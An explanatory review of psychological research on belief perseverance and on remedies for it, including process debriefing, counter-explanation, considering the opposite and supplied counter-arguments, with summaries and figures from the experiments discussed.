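# Reducing belief perseverance: process debriefing, counter-explanation, considering the opposite and detailed refutation

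## Process debriefing: telling people why a false belief may stay with them

Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief, wholly or partly, after learning that the evidence for it was false. Social psychologists began studying it in the 1970s, partly because they worried about their own methods. Many of their experiments relied on deceiving participants, and most researchers assumed that a short explanation at the end, the debriefing, would undo the effects of the deception. When experiments showed that it often did not, researchers began to look for remedies. Process debriefing, the earliest remedy covered here, explains belief perseverance itself to the person who may be subject to it. Other remedies have people write out why the opposite might be true (counter-explanation), prompt them to ask how they would judge a piece of evidence if it pointed the other way (considering the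 opposite), or give them the reasons why a claim is false (detailed refutation).

### The debriefing paradigm

Most of what psychologists know about perseverance comes from one kind of experiment, the debriefing paradigm. The experimenter gives people false evidence, tells them it was false, and then measures what they still believe. The evidence may be about the participants themselves, such as an invented test score, or about the world. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. They then told participants the cases were fictitious and asked what they personally believed about risk-taking and success in the job.

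An experimenter who invents all the evidence has a clear standard for how far people should revise their beliefs after debriefing. In ordinary life this is hard to judge, because when a new report contradicts an old one, both may deserve some weight. Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, reviews the argument that this difficulty goes away once the experimenter withdraws all the evidence. Nothing then supports the new belief, so it should return to baseline, which is either what the person believed before or what a group that never saw the false evidence believes. If people who saw opposite false evidence still differ afterward, the remaining difference is perseverance.

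Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers scatter):

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose people told they had succeeded estimate their score, on average, 3 points higher than people told they had failed, and the standard deviation is 6 points. Then d is 3/6, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A perfect debriefing would bring d to zero.

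The standard assumes that people believe the debriefing. Some psychologists have argued that participants have little reason to trust it more than the false feedback it withdraws, because the experimenter has just admitted to lying. Greenspan and Loftus (2021) mention a related worry in *What happens after debriefing?*, that participants may suspect the debriefing is setting them up for another deception. Some of what experimenters count as perseverance could therefore be distrust of the debriefing.

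Belief perseverance is closely related to the continued influence effect, in which people keep using retracted information when they draw later inferences. Connor Desai notes that researchers typically measure this effect with a fictional scenario. Participants might read a news story about a fire, learn partway through that the report of arson was wrong, and then answer questions about what happened. The experimenter counts how many answers still rely on arson. This correction retracts only one detail of the story, whereas the debriefing paradigm discredits the whole basis of the belief. Perseverance after debriefing is more surprising because someone whose test score was invented has no gap to fill, while a reader of the fire story still needs a cause for the fire.

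### The suicide-note experiments

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) introduced process debriefing in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. They asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of how perceptive they were about other people. The task was new to everyone, so nobody had a settled view of their own ability. The experimenters then told each participant that they had succeeded or failed, but had chosen this feedback at random beforehand, regardless of the participant's answers.

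Next, in the outcome debriefing, participants learned only that the feedback was false and how the experimenters had assigned it. They then estimated their real performance and ability. In the first experiment, with 60 female high-school students, the false feedback still affected these estimates. Students who had been told they failed rated themselves lower than those who had been told they succeeded.

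For the second experiment, Ross and colleagues recruited 144 female undergraduates and added observers, who watched each participant receive the feedback and overheard the debriefing. After an outcome debriefing, the observers kept their false impressions too. This counts against the idea that people hold on to a discredited score because it flatters them, since the observers had no pride at stake in someone else's score. Participants had also held on to failure as well as success, which already cast some doubt on that idea. Ross and colleagues instead proposed an explanation based on how people interpret what they see, particularly the reasons they find for an outcome, which can persist after they learn that the outcome was invented.

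Some participants in this experiment received the process debriefing, which contained everything in the outcome debriefing and also described belief perseverance. It explained that impressions formed from false feedback can survive its withdrawal and leave people with a mistaken view of themselves. This was "generally" enough to remove the false self-perceptions, but Ross and colleagues, in their summary of the results, did not claim the same for observers. The warning may help observers less because they have less reason to think it is meant for them.

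The design also cannot distinguish participants who changed their minds from those who only changed their answers. Participants hear that people in their position tend to misjudge themselves, and minutes later they must judge themselves in front of the experimenter who told them this. They know what a sensible answer looks like, so some may adjust the number they write down without changing what they believe.

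### Whether the explanation does the work

Process debriefing works by informing people, so it matters how much information can do. In *The Transparency of Denial*, Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985) told people before the task that the feedback would be false. The feedback still swayed their estimates of how well they had performed, though not their ratings of their own ability. Knowing the truth before they could form an impression protected them only in part, so late disclosure cannot be the whole reason outcome debriefing fails.

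A process debriefing also tells people how their own judgment is likely to err, but leaves them the difficult task of correcting for it. Someone who received false praise can infer from the explanation that their estimate is probably too high, but not by how much.

McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007) repeated the suicide-note comparison and, as Miketta reports, found much the same pattern, with outcome debriefing ineffective and process debriefing doing better. But they suspected a simpler cause, that participants who hear their score was fake may still wonder what their real score was and use the fake one as a starting point for guessing it. So they wrote a "revised outcome debriefing," which added that the test itself was invalid and measured no ability. This version removed the effect of the feedback more thoroughly than process debriefing did, and only it stopped participants from brooding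 over the result afterward.

This finding changes the interpretation of the 1975 result. The original outcome debriefing was incomplete because it discredited only the score, not the test, so participants could still reasonably wonder how good they were at it. Once the experimenter discredited the test as well, people had little need for an explanation of perseverance. McFarland and colleagues also speculated that their version is easier for people because they don't have to make a deliberate effort to correct themselves.

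The revised version also has limits. Spotting fake suicide notes matters little to most people, and Miketta and Friese (2019), in *Debriefed but still troubled?*, tested the debriefing with hurtful feedback. In five experiments, which also form part of Miketta's thesis, participants received false feedback about their intelligence or about their attractiveness and likeability. Some were debriefed before they reported their mood, self-esteem and view of themselves, or before a test of how readily they saw hostility in others. Negative feedback was largely as harmful with the debriefing as without it, even when the experimenter debriefed participants in person, and some aftereffects lasted at least a day.

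Much of what Miketta and Friese measured was feeling, and feelings may respond to correction differently from beliefs. Sherman and Kim (2002) argued that affect resists correction because the person really did experience it, whether or not the information behind it was true. They gave people Chinese characters with invented pleasant or unpleasant meanings, then supplied the true, neutral ones. Participants remembered the true meanings but still preferred the characters that had first been given pleasant ones. If Sherman and Kim are right, explaining perseverance may correct people's estimates of their ability without removing the hurt caused by the feedback. The ego-threat experiments do not settle this for process debriefing, because they used the revised version.

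The closest modern test of whether an explanation adds anything comes from research on eyewitness memory. In their second study, Greenspan and Loftus showed 439 students a short video of a theft and then asked them questions about it. For about half the students, the questions included two falsehoods: that a woman's gray jacket was red, and that the thief took a camera, when he had taken a wallet. The students then received no debriefing, a typical one that disclosed the presence of misinformation, or an enhanced one. The enhanced debriefing described in more detail how memory errors arise and what they can lead to, and assured students that such errors are normal. It also identified the falsehood about the stolen item but did not mention the jacket.

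About eight days later, the students took the memory test again. The table shows how many of those who had first accepted each falsehood still accepted it.

| Falsehood accepted at first | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen item (named in the enhanced version) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Jacket color (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

Everyone in the enhanced group read the same explanation of how memory goes wrong, which applied equally to both falsehoods. The explanation made almost no difference to the error about the jacket, which the students had not been told about. Hearing which detail was false did help. The enhanced group still agreed most strongly that they had learned a lot from the study, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.5 after the typical debriefing and 3.0 without one.

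Greenspan and Loftus's study differs from process debriefing in two ways. They explained memory errors rather than why beliefs survive, and the students who read about the jacket never learned that it was a target, whereas Ross's participants knew exactly which score to distrust. An explanation might still help someone who already knows what was false, but the result is evidence against relying on a general explanation alone.

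A study by Oeberst and colleagues, described in *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), comes close to testing explanation without disclosure. Over three interviews, the researchers led participants to remember plausible childhood events that had not happened. They then reminded participants that a memory can come from photographs or family stories, and explained that people partly reconstruct what they remember. This reduced false memories much more than it reduced belief in the events. Among participants who had been under the heaviest suggestion, the share reporting a false memory fell from 56 to 23 percent, but about 60 percent still accepted that the event had taken place. A year later, after a full debriefing, about a quarter still accepted or remembered it.

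### How long a debriefing lasts

Ross and colleagues measured beliefs in the same session as the debriefing. Evidence over days or months comes from later deception studies, most of them about false memories and fake news, and their results are encouraging on the whole. Greene and colleagues used details from a relative to try to persuade 123 adults that they had got lost in a shopping center at age five. They checked for false memories and beliefs immediately after the debriefing and again after a delay, and judged the debriefing successful.

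Everyone in that study received the same full but ordinary debriefing, which explained the false event and where it came from. The researchers deliberately left out the kind of teaching about memory that Oeberst and colleagues had used. The result is evidence that an ordinary debriefing can work, but it does not support the idea that debriefing works because it includes a process explanation. If anything, it counts against that idea, although the two studies differed in too many ways to compare directly.

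A larger study has a similar gap. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) recontacted readers of an Irish news site who had seen invented stories about COVID-19, including one about coffee drinkers having milder symptoms, and had then received a detailed debriefing. A week later, false memories and beliefs about those stories had declined, and the stories' small effects on planned health behavior had disappeared. Returning participants also believed new fake stories less readily. Greene and Murphy had no group that went without a debriefing, because they did not want to leave people misinformed during a pandemic. Instead, they showed each person half of the fake stories in the first session and kept the other half for comparison at the follow-up. They also had no group that received only an outcome debriefing. The final sample included 1,547 of the 4,228 people who had completed the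 original study, and those who came back may have been more conscientious than those who did not.

The longest of these fake-news follow-ups lasted six months. In *Fool me twice* (2020), Murphy and colleagues compared 474 new recruits with 630 people who had earlier seen fabricated political stories and been debriefed about them. The returning participants were less likely to report false memories, both of stories they had seen before and of new fake ones. Greene and Murphy point out, however, that six months is long enough for misinformation to fade on its own.

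A debriefing can remove a false belief and still leave some of the false memory. Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, used doctored video to persuade 20 people that they had performed simple actions, such as saluting, when they had not. Four hours later the researchers told them which clips were fake. Belief in the faked actions, on an eight-point scale, fell from 5.93 to 2.63, about level with the 2.83 for actions that nobody had suggested. Ratings of how strongly people remembered the faked actions fell less, from 5.78 to 3.73, and stayed above the 2.55 for the unsuggested ones. A follow-up that measures only memory will therefore underestimate how well the debriefing corrected the belief.

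Debriefing is harder when the false belief is political. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found that misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with a placebo text. Among people who read a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than with the placebo, and the difference between the two figures was too uncertain to show that the debriefing helped. The same kind of debriefing worked fairly well on harmless myths, such as the claim that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

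The version that worked on political claims did not explain belief perseverance. Clayton and colleagues gave people a full fact-check soon after the false content, then required them to click a button affirming that they had seen false information for the purposes of research. In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 participants, this improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 1.25, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. The design does not separate the effects of the fact-check, its timing and the click. No one questioned the participants again later, so the click may have secured their agreement only for the length of the survey.

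## Counter-explanation: writing the case for the other side

Process debriefing warns people that a false belief may stay with them, but it doesn't address the reasons they have found for the belief. Counter-explanation addresses those reasons by having people write the case for the opposite belief after a debriefing. It builds on a theory Ross and colleagues proposed after the suicide-note experiments, that people keep their explanations for what they saw even after the evidence is discredited.

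### How an explanation outlives its evidence

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the theory with a scientist who learns of fossils in a region and works out why early humans might have lived there. If the fossils later turn out to be worthless as evidence, the scientist's reasons still make it seem likely that early humans lived there. Although the scientist thought of those reasons only because of the fossils, the reasons no longer depend on them.

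Explaining something can make people believe it more, even without evidence. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment by Ross, Lepper and colleagues in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories, then explained why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, yet explaining it made them think it more likely.

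The firefighter studies applied this idea to perseverance. In the first experiment, 60 Stanford students read the two invented cases, which included each firefighter's choices between a risky and a cautious option in five dilemmas. Each student then wrote a page explaining how risk-taking seemed to relate to success. Students who saw risk-taking succeed often described a firefighter who braves danger to save people from a burning building while a timid colleague stands by. Those who saw caution succeed described someone who weighs the dangers before acting, and a reckless colleague who puts everyone at risk.

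The experimenters then told two-thirds of these students that the evidence was invented. This weakened their beliefs only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. In interviews afterward, the students described the debriefing accurately and none of them doubted it. They thought the relationship they had explained was true even though the two cases were invented. Several worried that the experimenters would not be able to convince anyone of the opposite. Distrust of the debriefing is therefore unlikely to explain why their beliefs persisted.

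Some students had misread the task and restated what was in the two files instead of giving a general reason why risk-taking should help or hurt. Their beliefs survived the debriefing less well than those of students who had given a general reason. This fits the theory, because a restatement of two cases gives no support to a belief once students learn that the cases were invented. But this is only a correlation, and students who already found the relationship convincing may have found it easier to think of general reasons. In the second experiment the correlation was weaker and not significant.

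That second experiment randomly assigned 60 students, in six groups of ten, to explain the relationship or not. Afterward the students estimated what percentage of successful and unsuccessful firefighters' choices would be risky. Subtracting the unsuccessful percentage from the successful one shows what relationship a student believed in, with a positive number linking risk-taking to success. Without a debriefing, students who had seen risk-taking succeed averaged 54.0 and those who had seen it fail averaged −57.4, a gap of 111.4 points. The table gives this gap for each condition, along with the gaps on two other measures.

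| Gap between students shown opposite evidence | No debriefing | Explanation, then debriefing | Debriefing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in general (percentage points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| Risky choices on five new dilemmas (percentage points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predicted success of four new trainees (scale from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Debriefing removed about half of the gap in the first row among students who had not written an explanation, but only a third among those who had first written one. The effect of explaining was statistically significant when Anderson and colleagues combined the three measures, but not on the first measure alone. Each group had only ten students, so these estimates are rough.

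The experiment also had no group that wrote an explanation but received no debriefing, so explaining might have made the belief stronger from the start without making it harder to correct. *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting* (Davies, 1997) offers some evidence on this. Participants either wrote their own explanation of an outcome or read one that Davies supplied. After Davies discredited the outcome, those who had written their own kept more of the belief, even when people judged the supplied explanations to be better. Without the discrediting, the two groups did not differ. Writing an explanation seems to affect how much of the belief survives a correction more than how strong it is at first.

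When Fleming and Arrowood (1979) distracted people so that they could not explain the evidence, perseverance disappeared. Hirt and Markman cite a 1983 study by Anderson in which people were still more confident of a theory a week after explaining it.

A more recent study found little sign that explanations bias people, though it did not test perseverance. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), 112 online workers and 166 psychology students read about four experiments. Some saw only the design, some also saw the result, and some saw the result with an explanation. Munnich and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that a result with an explanation would make other results harder to imagine. They found no reliable effect. However, every participant had to explain an alternative result before giving any ratings, and they suspect that this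 removed the bias. If so, all the participants had received something close to counter-explanation.

### Explaining the other side, before or after

People try to explain things mainly when something striking or unexpected prompts them. Anderson and colleagues therefore assumed that a debriefing does not lead people to explain the opposite relationship on their own. They ended their paper with two suggestions, counter-explanation and asking people to list possible reasons for each relationship before showing them any evidence.

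*Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories* (Anderson, 1982) tested counter-explanation and "inoculation," Anderson's term for having people explain both sides in advance. The word now usually refers to a different technique, which warns people that they may be misled and shows them examples of how. Anderson's version, which contains no warning, gives people practice in seeing how easily they can explain either result. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) reports that both techniques reduced perseverance. Anderson and Sechler (1986) also found that counter-explanation helped.

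Both techniques rest on the idea, proposed by Anderson and New in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, that a person's beliefs may depend on which causal arguments come to mind more readily. A debriefing removes the evidence for a belief but leaves the person with arguments only in its favor. Writing the opposing case gives them some arguments against it.

Hirt and Markman measured this balance with the firefighter materials. They rewrote the two cases to show no relationship, and asked some of the 307 students to explain a hypothetical one. Students then gave ratings on a 13-point scale, where 7 meant no relationship and higher numbers meant that risk-taking helps. Those who explained nothing averaged 8.24. Those who explained only why risk-taking might help averaged 10.12, and those who explained only why it might hurt averaged 5.87. Students who explained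 both averaged 8.69 or 8.93, depending on the order, and neither figure differed significantly from 8.24.

The students who explained both sides returned to the mildly positive view of students who explained neither, rather than just moving to the middle of the scale. A remedy for perseverance should restore this kind of baseline view. But Hirt and Markman never gave the students false evidence or debriefed them, so the experiment shows only that a second explanation can offset a first.

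The averages of 10.12 and 5.87 also suggest a risk, because explaining one side was enough to shift the views of people who had no false belief to correct. Someone who writes only the opposing case after a debriefing could, in principle, end up believing the opposite too strongly. Prior explanation of both sides avoids this by having people argue equally for each relationship. But it takes a lot of work, since people would have to do it before reading anything that might later prove false, including a great deal that is true. Siebert and Siebert considered this impractical and left it out of their experiment.

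### A comparison with two easier methods

Counter-explanation also takes effort, so Siebert and Siebert compared it with two methods that only require people to read. They recruited 366 people aged 18 to 35, most of them in the UK, and returned to the firefighter topic. Everyone read an invented research summary and two invented cases suggesting that risk-taking firefighters do better, and then learned that all of it was made up. Siebert and Siebert then assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

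- **Counter-explanation.** People wrote at least three arguments that risk-taking firefighters do worse, after reading one as an example.
- **Counter-speech.** People read three such arguments and took time to consider them and think of others. Counter-speech is Siebert and Siebert's term for a refutation with ready-made arguments.
- **Awareness training.** People read a short text that described belief perseverance, illustrated it with an imagined real-life situation and warned them about it. This is close to process debriefing, but for a belief about the world instead of oneself.
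- **Control.** People filled in an unrelated questionnaire.

Siebert and Siebert measured opinions at the start, after the false evidence, after the retraction and after the treatment. They changed the questions each time so that people could not repeat earlier answers. Scores ran from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no relationship. The average across all 366 people rose from 4.26 to 5.55 after the false evidence and fell to 5.10 after the retraction, which removed only about a third of the shift.

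Siebert and Siebert based the comparison on only the 251 of these people who showed perseverance, meaning their scores were at least 0.2 points above their own starting point both before and after the retraction.

| Group | Start | After retraction | After treatment | Share of surviving shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-explanation | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 | 42% |
| Awareness training | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 | 44% |
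| Counter-speech | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 | 109% |
| Control | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 | 2% |

The last column is calculated from the averages. In the counter-explanation group, 5.33 − 4.01 = 1.32 points of the shift remained after the retraction. The treatment then lowered the average by 5.33 − 4.78 = 0.55 points, about 42 percent of 1.32. Compared with the control group, Cohen's d was 0.43 for counter-explanation, 0.44 for awareness training and 1.36 for counter-speech.

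Writing arguments thus worked about as well as reading a general warning, and much less well than reading someone else's arguments. Siebert and Siebert suggest that some people did not make the effort, or tried and could not think of good arguments, but their study measured neither. Davies's experiments make the second possibility plausible, because people who had written their own explanation of an outcome came up with fewer reasons against it than people who had read an explanation.

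The two smaller effects are also less secure than the large one. After correction for multiple comparisons, the result for counter-explanation was right at the threshold for significance. Siebert and Siebert had calculated that they needed 276 people who showed belief perseverance, but they checked the size of the effect as the data came in and stopped at 251. Looking at results before deciding when to stop makes a chance finding more likely. This is a concern for a result at the threshold, though it matters little for an effect as large as that of counter-speech.

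The result for awareness training does not necessarily conflict with Greenspan and Loftus's finding about the jacket, because the firefighter participants already knew exactly what was false. But all three treatments began by repeating that the research was invented, and the control group got no such reminder. Some of the 44 percent may therefore come from hearing the retraction twice, and the experiment cannot show how much the description of perseverance added.

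### Whether supplied arguments debias or persuade

Counter-speech brought people's beliefs back to where they had started, which is a complete success by the usual standard of the debriefing paradigm. But all the supplied arguments favored the conclusion opposite to the invented study's. They could have lowered the average without weakening the study's influence, by pushing people the other way about as strongly.

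Suppose the arguments lower anyone's score by 1.4 points. A misled person at 5.4 drops to 4.0 and appears cured. A person who never saw the false study and starts at 4.0 drops to 2.6, a belief produced by the arguments alone. Testing for this effect would require giving counter-speech to people who had never been misled, which Siebert and Siebert did not do. They also used false evidence in only one direction. Anderson and colleagues had misled half of their students in each direction, so a remedy that merely pushed everyone toward one answer would not have closed the gap between the groups.

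The counter-speech group may have overcorrected slightly. Its average opinion finished 0.12 points below where it started, though a difference this small could be due to chance. Siebert and Siebert acknowledge that the technique might work too strongly, and a statistical test could not confirm that the group's final opinions were equivalent to its initial ones.

The choice of participants may also hide some overcorrection. The 251 people in the comparison started at about 4.0 on average, while the 115 left out started at about 4.8. Some of that difference is probably real, since people who already think highly of risk-taking have less room to move up. But people whose first score was low by chance were also more likely to meet the criterion for perseverance. If there were many such people, the group's true baseline was higher than 4.0, and counter-speech took people further below it than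 the table shows. The published comparison also leaves out people who had already dropped the false belief, although a correction outside an experiment would reach them too.

The same objection applies to counter-explanation, because participants also argue for only one side. But those who wrote counter-explanations stayed well above their starting point, so there is no sign that the method overcorrected in this experiment.

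Counter-speech can persuade people past their starting point, which is not necessarily a fault. Baseline is the right target only if a debriefing puts nothing in place of the evidence it withdraws, and counter-speech adds new arguments. If those arguments are good, a reasonable person should end up believing the claim less than they did at the start. Returning exactly to the starting point would mean giving the new arguments too little weight or the discredited study too much. A fact-checker who knows that a claim is false may want to move people further from it. Doing so is a problem for an experimenter who has to return participants to the views they came in with, or when nobody knows the right answer. The experimenters in the 1980 studies told their students that they themselves did not know how risk-taking relates to success in firefighting.

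If both influences are still present, the false belief could return once people forget the supplied arguments, provided they still remember their reasons for it. Siebert and Siebert took their last measurement right after the treatment, in a session that typically lasted 23 minutes, so they could not have detected a later return. Davies found that self-written explanations survive discrediting better than supplied ones, which suggests that the effects of counter-explanation might last longer than its immediate results imply. But Munnich and colleagues cite work by Maguire and colleagues (2011) in which a supplied explanation made a surprising event seem less surprising than one people had to find themselves. None of these studies compared self-written and supplied counter-arguments after a delay.

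The firefighter topic limits all of these results. Siebert and Siebert assume that most participants had never thought about the question before the experiment, which may have made them easier to mislead and perhaps easier to correct. They think counter-explanation is best suited to important decisions, where people have a reason to put in the effort. But people may already have their own arguments about such decisions, and the experiment did not test counter-explanation on any topic of that kind.

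## Considering the opposite while judging evidence

Counter-explanation gives people new arguments after a false belief has formed. Considering the opposite can start earlier, while people are still evaluating a piece of evidence. They ask themselves how they would judge it if it supported the opposite conclusion. Francis Bacon noticed centuries ago that people neglect possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, and Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed this technique as a remedy in *Considering the opposite*.

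### Two experiments on fairness

One of their experiments dealt with biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's view and find fault with evidence that doesn't. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. In earlier work with this design, each side had thought the study it agreed with was better, and both sides had become more convinced of their views after reading the mixed evidence.

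Lord and colleagues told some participants to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. For example, an opponent of the death penalty might dismiss a comparison of two states because the states differ in too many other ways. The opponent should then ask whether they would have raised the same objection if the state with the death penalty had had more murders.

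The other experiment was about how people test an impression of someone's personality. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, had asked some people to find out in an interview whether a stranger was an extravert, and others whether the stranger was an introvert. People mostly chose questions that would bring out evidence for the type they were checking. For example, almost anyone asked how they would liven up a party will give a fairly extraverted answer.

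In their two experiments, with 150 participants in total, Lord and colleagues induced the strategy both through explicit instructions and through materials that made the opposite possibility more salient, so that someone checking for extraversion would also have introversion in mind. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Hirt and Markman report that this instruction did not reduce bias at all.

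The comparison with the plain instruction to be fair tests two simpler explanations. If people judge unfairly because they aren't trying to be fair, asking them to try should help. If they change their answers only to oblige the experimenter, the instruction should work at least as well as the question about the opposite result, since it makes the experimenter's wishes just as obvious. But only the question tells people what a fair judge would do, so someone eager to please might manage to judge fairly only with that guidance. Changing the materials is less open to this objection.

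People may also fail to act on a request to be fair because they believe they already are. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, found that both analysts and students rated themselves as less biased than the average person. Their ratings did not correlate with how biased they were on a test.

Motivation may still matter. Hirt and Markman cite a 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which people showed no biased assimilation when they expected to have their judgments compared with those of experts and to justify them to others, even though nobody had taught them a strategy. Expecting to justify a judgment may prompt people to look for the other side on their own.

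Neither of the 1984 experiments discredited any evidence. The death penalty studies were not retracted, and the interviewers had no false impression to give up. The experiments tested biases that help beliefs survive, so they bear on perseverance only indirectly. Later papers often miss this distinction. Hirt and Markman, for instance, list the work alongside Anderson's counter-explanation experiments as showing that considering the opposite reduces the effect of explaining an outcome, but the 1984 experiments did not measure that effect.

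After a complete retraction, people no longer need to judge how good the evidence was. Considering the opposite could still help then if it led them to doubt the reasons they had found for the belief, but the 1984 experiments did not test this.

### Why an alternative helps

Hirt and Markman considered three possible reasons why explaining an alternative changes people's minds. People might average the two cases they have made. They might become so unsure that they choose answers near the middle of the scale. Or explaining a second outcome might show them that the matter is less predictable than they thought, leading them to imagine further outcomes they weren't asked about. Hirt and Markman favored this last account, which they called simulation.

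These accounts are hard to tell apart when people explain only an outcome and its opposite, because the average of two opposites is near the middle anyway. Hirt and Markman therefore had some students in their firefighter study explain a third possibility, that risk-taking has nothing to do with success. Those who explained only this averaged 8.10 on the 13-point scale, close to the 8.24 of students who explained nothing. The table compares the accounts for students who explained two relationships. The averaging column is calculated from the scores of students who explained only one relationship.

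| Relationships explained | Averaging | Uncertainty | Simulation | Observed, by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking hurts; no relationship | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 8.24 and 8.46 |
| Risk-taking helps; risk-taking hurts | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 8.69 and 8.93 |
| Risk-taking helps; no relationship | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 8.38 and 8.57 |

If averaging explained the results, scores in the top and bottom rows would differ by about two points, but they are almost the same. If uncertainty explained them, scores would be about 7, but all the groups were reliably above that. Students who had explained two relationships were as confident as everyone else, and about as many of them hedged when giving their reasons (27 percent, against 23 percent of those who had explained one). They were as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had.

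Hirt and Markman tested whether the alternative has to favor the other side. They gave 548 students statistics on two invented high-school football teams, Norwood and Medway, and had most of them explain a close or a convincing win by one team. Some then explained a second result, which for some of those students was another win by the same team with a different margin.

These students still remembered the facts selectively. Among those who had explained two Medway wins, 69 percent of the recalled facts that favored one team favored Medway, compared with 56 percent among those who had explained two Norwood wins. Yet the two groups' predictions for the game did not differ reliably from each other or from those of students who had explained nothing. This result fits poorly with the idea, described earlier, that belief follows whichever arguments come to mind most readily, because these students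 had written arguments for only one team and remembered relatively more facts in its favor.

Some of this could be due simply to a reminder that the question was open, which may have weakened the influence of the first explanation. Before the second task, the instructions reminded students that the game had not been played yet or, in the firefighter study, that other relationships were possible. Students who explained only one outcome did math problems at that point instead.

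The third study makes the reminder a less likely cause. In May and June 1993, Hirt and Markman recruited 115 baseball fans and asked most of them to explain how the Montreal Expos might win their seven-team division. All of these fans read that nobody yet knew the winner. Some of them then explained how another team might win, and everyone estimated the Expos' chances.

| Teams explained | Estimated chance of an Expos win |
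|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team in their first season, and almost no one thought they could win. Fans who explained how the Marlins might win were about as confident in their prediction for the Expos as those who had explained nothing else. The pattern also held within the groups, where fans who thought the second team was less likely to win rated the Expos' chances higher.

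This study also has the best evidence for simulation. Fans who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs did not rank that team any higher afterward, but they did rank the Philadelphia Phillies higher, at about second place on average, compared with about third among fans who had explained only an Expos win. The Phillies were leading the division at the time, but neither group had been asked about them. Explaining a win by one credible rival seems to have reminded fans of a better one. Each group had only about 19 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

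Hirt and Markman explain the Marlins result by proposing that people judge how likely an outcome is partly by how easily they can imagine a route to it. A credible alternative is easy to imagine and suggests that there may be others. When the alternative is far-fetched, people try hard to imagine it and come up with little, and they may conclude that the first outcome was the likely one all along. This suggests that when the exact opposite of a false belief is hard to believe, considering a more moderate alternative may work better as a correction. But the outcomes in these studies were hypothetical from the start, and nobody has shown that the same holds after a retraction.

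### How many reasons to ask for

If people judge a possibility by how easily they can argue for it, asking them for a long list of arguments could backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested this on hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that its outcome was always likely. Students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The researchers told most of them who had won, naming the British to some and the Gurkhas to others. They then asked for either two or ten thoughts on how the other side could have won.

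The second of the two experiments, with 79 students, is more informative because it included people who knew the outcome but listed nothing. All the students estimated what chance of victory they would have given the winner if they had not known the result.

| Group | Estimated chance of the winner's victory |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew it, asked for two thoughts | 54% |
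| Knew it, asked for ten thoughts | 68% |

The students who had to find ten thoughts against the outcome produced nearly nine on average, far more than anyone else, yet they were the most convinced that it had been likely. They rated the task's difficulty at a median of 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3 for two thoughts. Sanna and colleagues infer that students took the difficulty as a sign that there were few ways the war could have gone differently. Asking for two thoughts avoided this, but the drop from 58 to 54 percent was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a long list backfires than that a short one helps.

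In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), Sanna and Schwarz report that the backfire disappeared when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. That fits the explanation, because if a task is hard only because someone knows little about the subject, the difficulty is not evidence of how many alternatives exist.

There is a serious reason for caution about both papers. By 2013, journals had retracted eight of Sanna's articles, including one on this kind of effect, over problems with the data. The 2002 paper was not among them. But Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) found that all nine effects it examined from Sanna's papers on ease of thinking were larger than one standard deviation, while a typical effect in this field is about 0.4. Schwarz replied that the theory predicts the direction of such effects, not their size, and that there was no reason to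 doubt the pattern would replicate. Schwarz also said that Sanna had run the experiments without Schwarz present.

Nestler's two experiments on belief perseverance itself, published as *Belief Perseverance*, add to Sanna's evidence for a backfire. People listed few or many reasons and rated the reported outcome after a debriefing. When the reasons favored an alternative outcome, people who listed many showed more perseverance than both those who listed few and a standard group. When the reasons favored the reported outcome, the result reversed, and people who listed many showed no perseverance.

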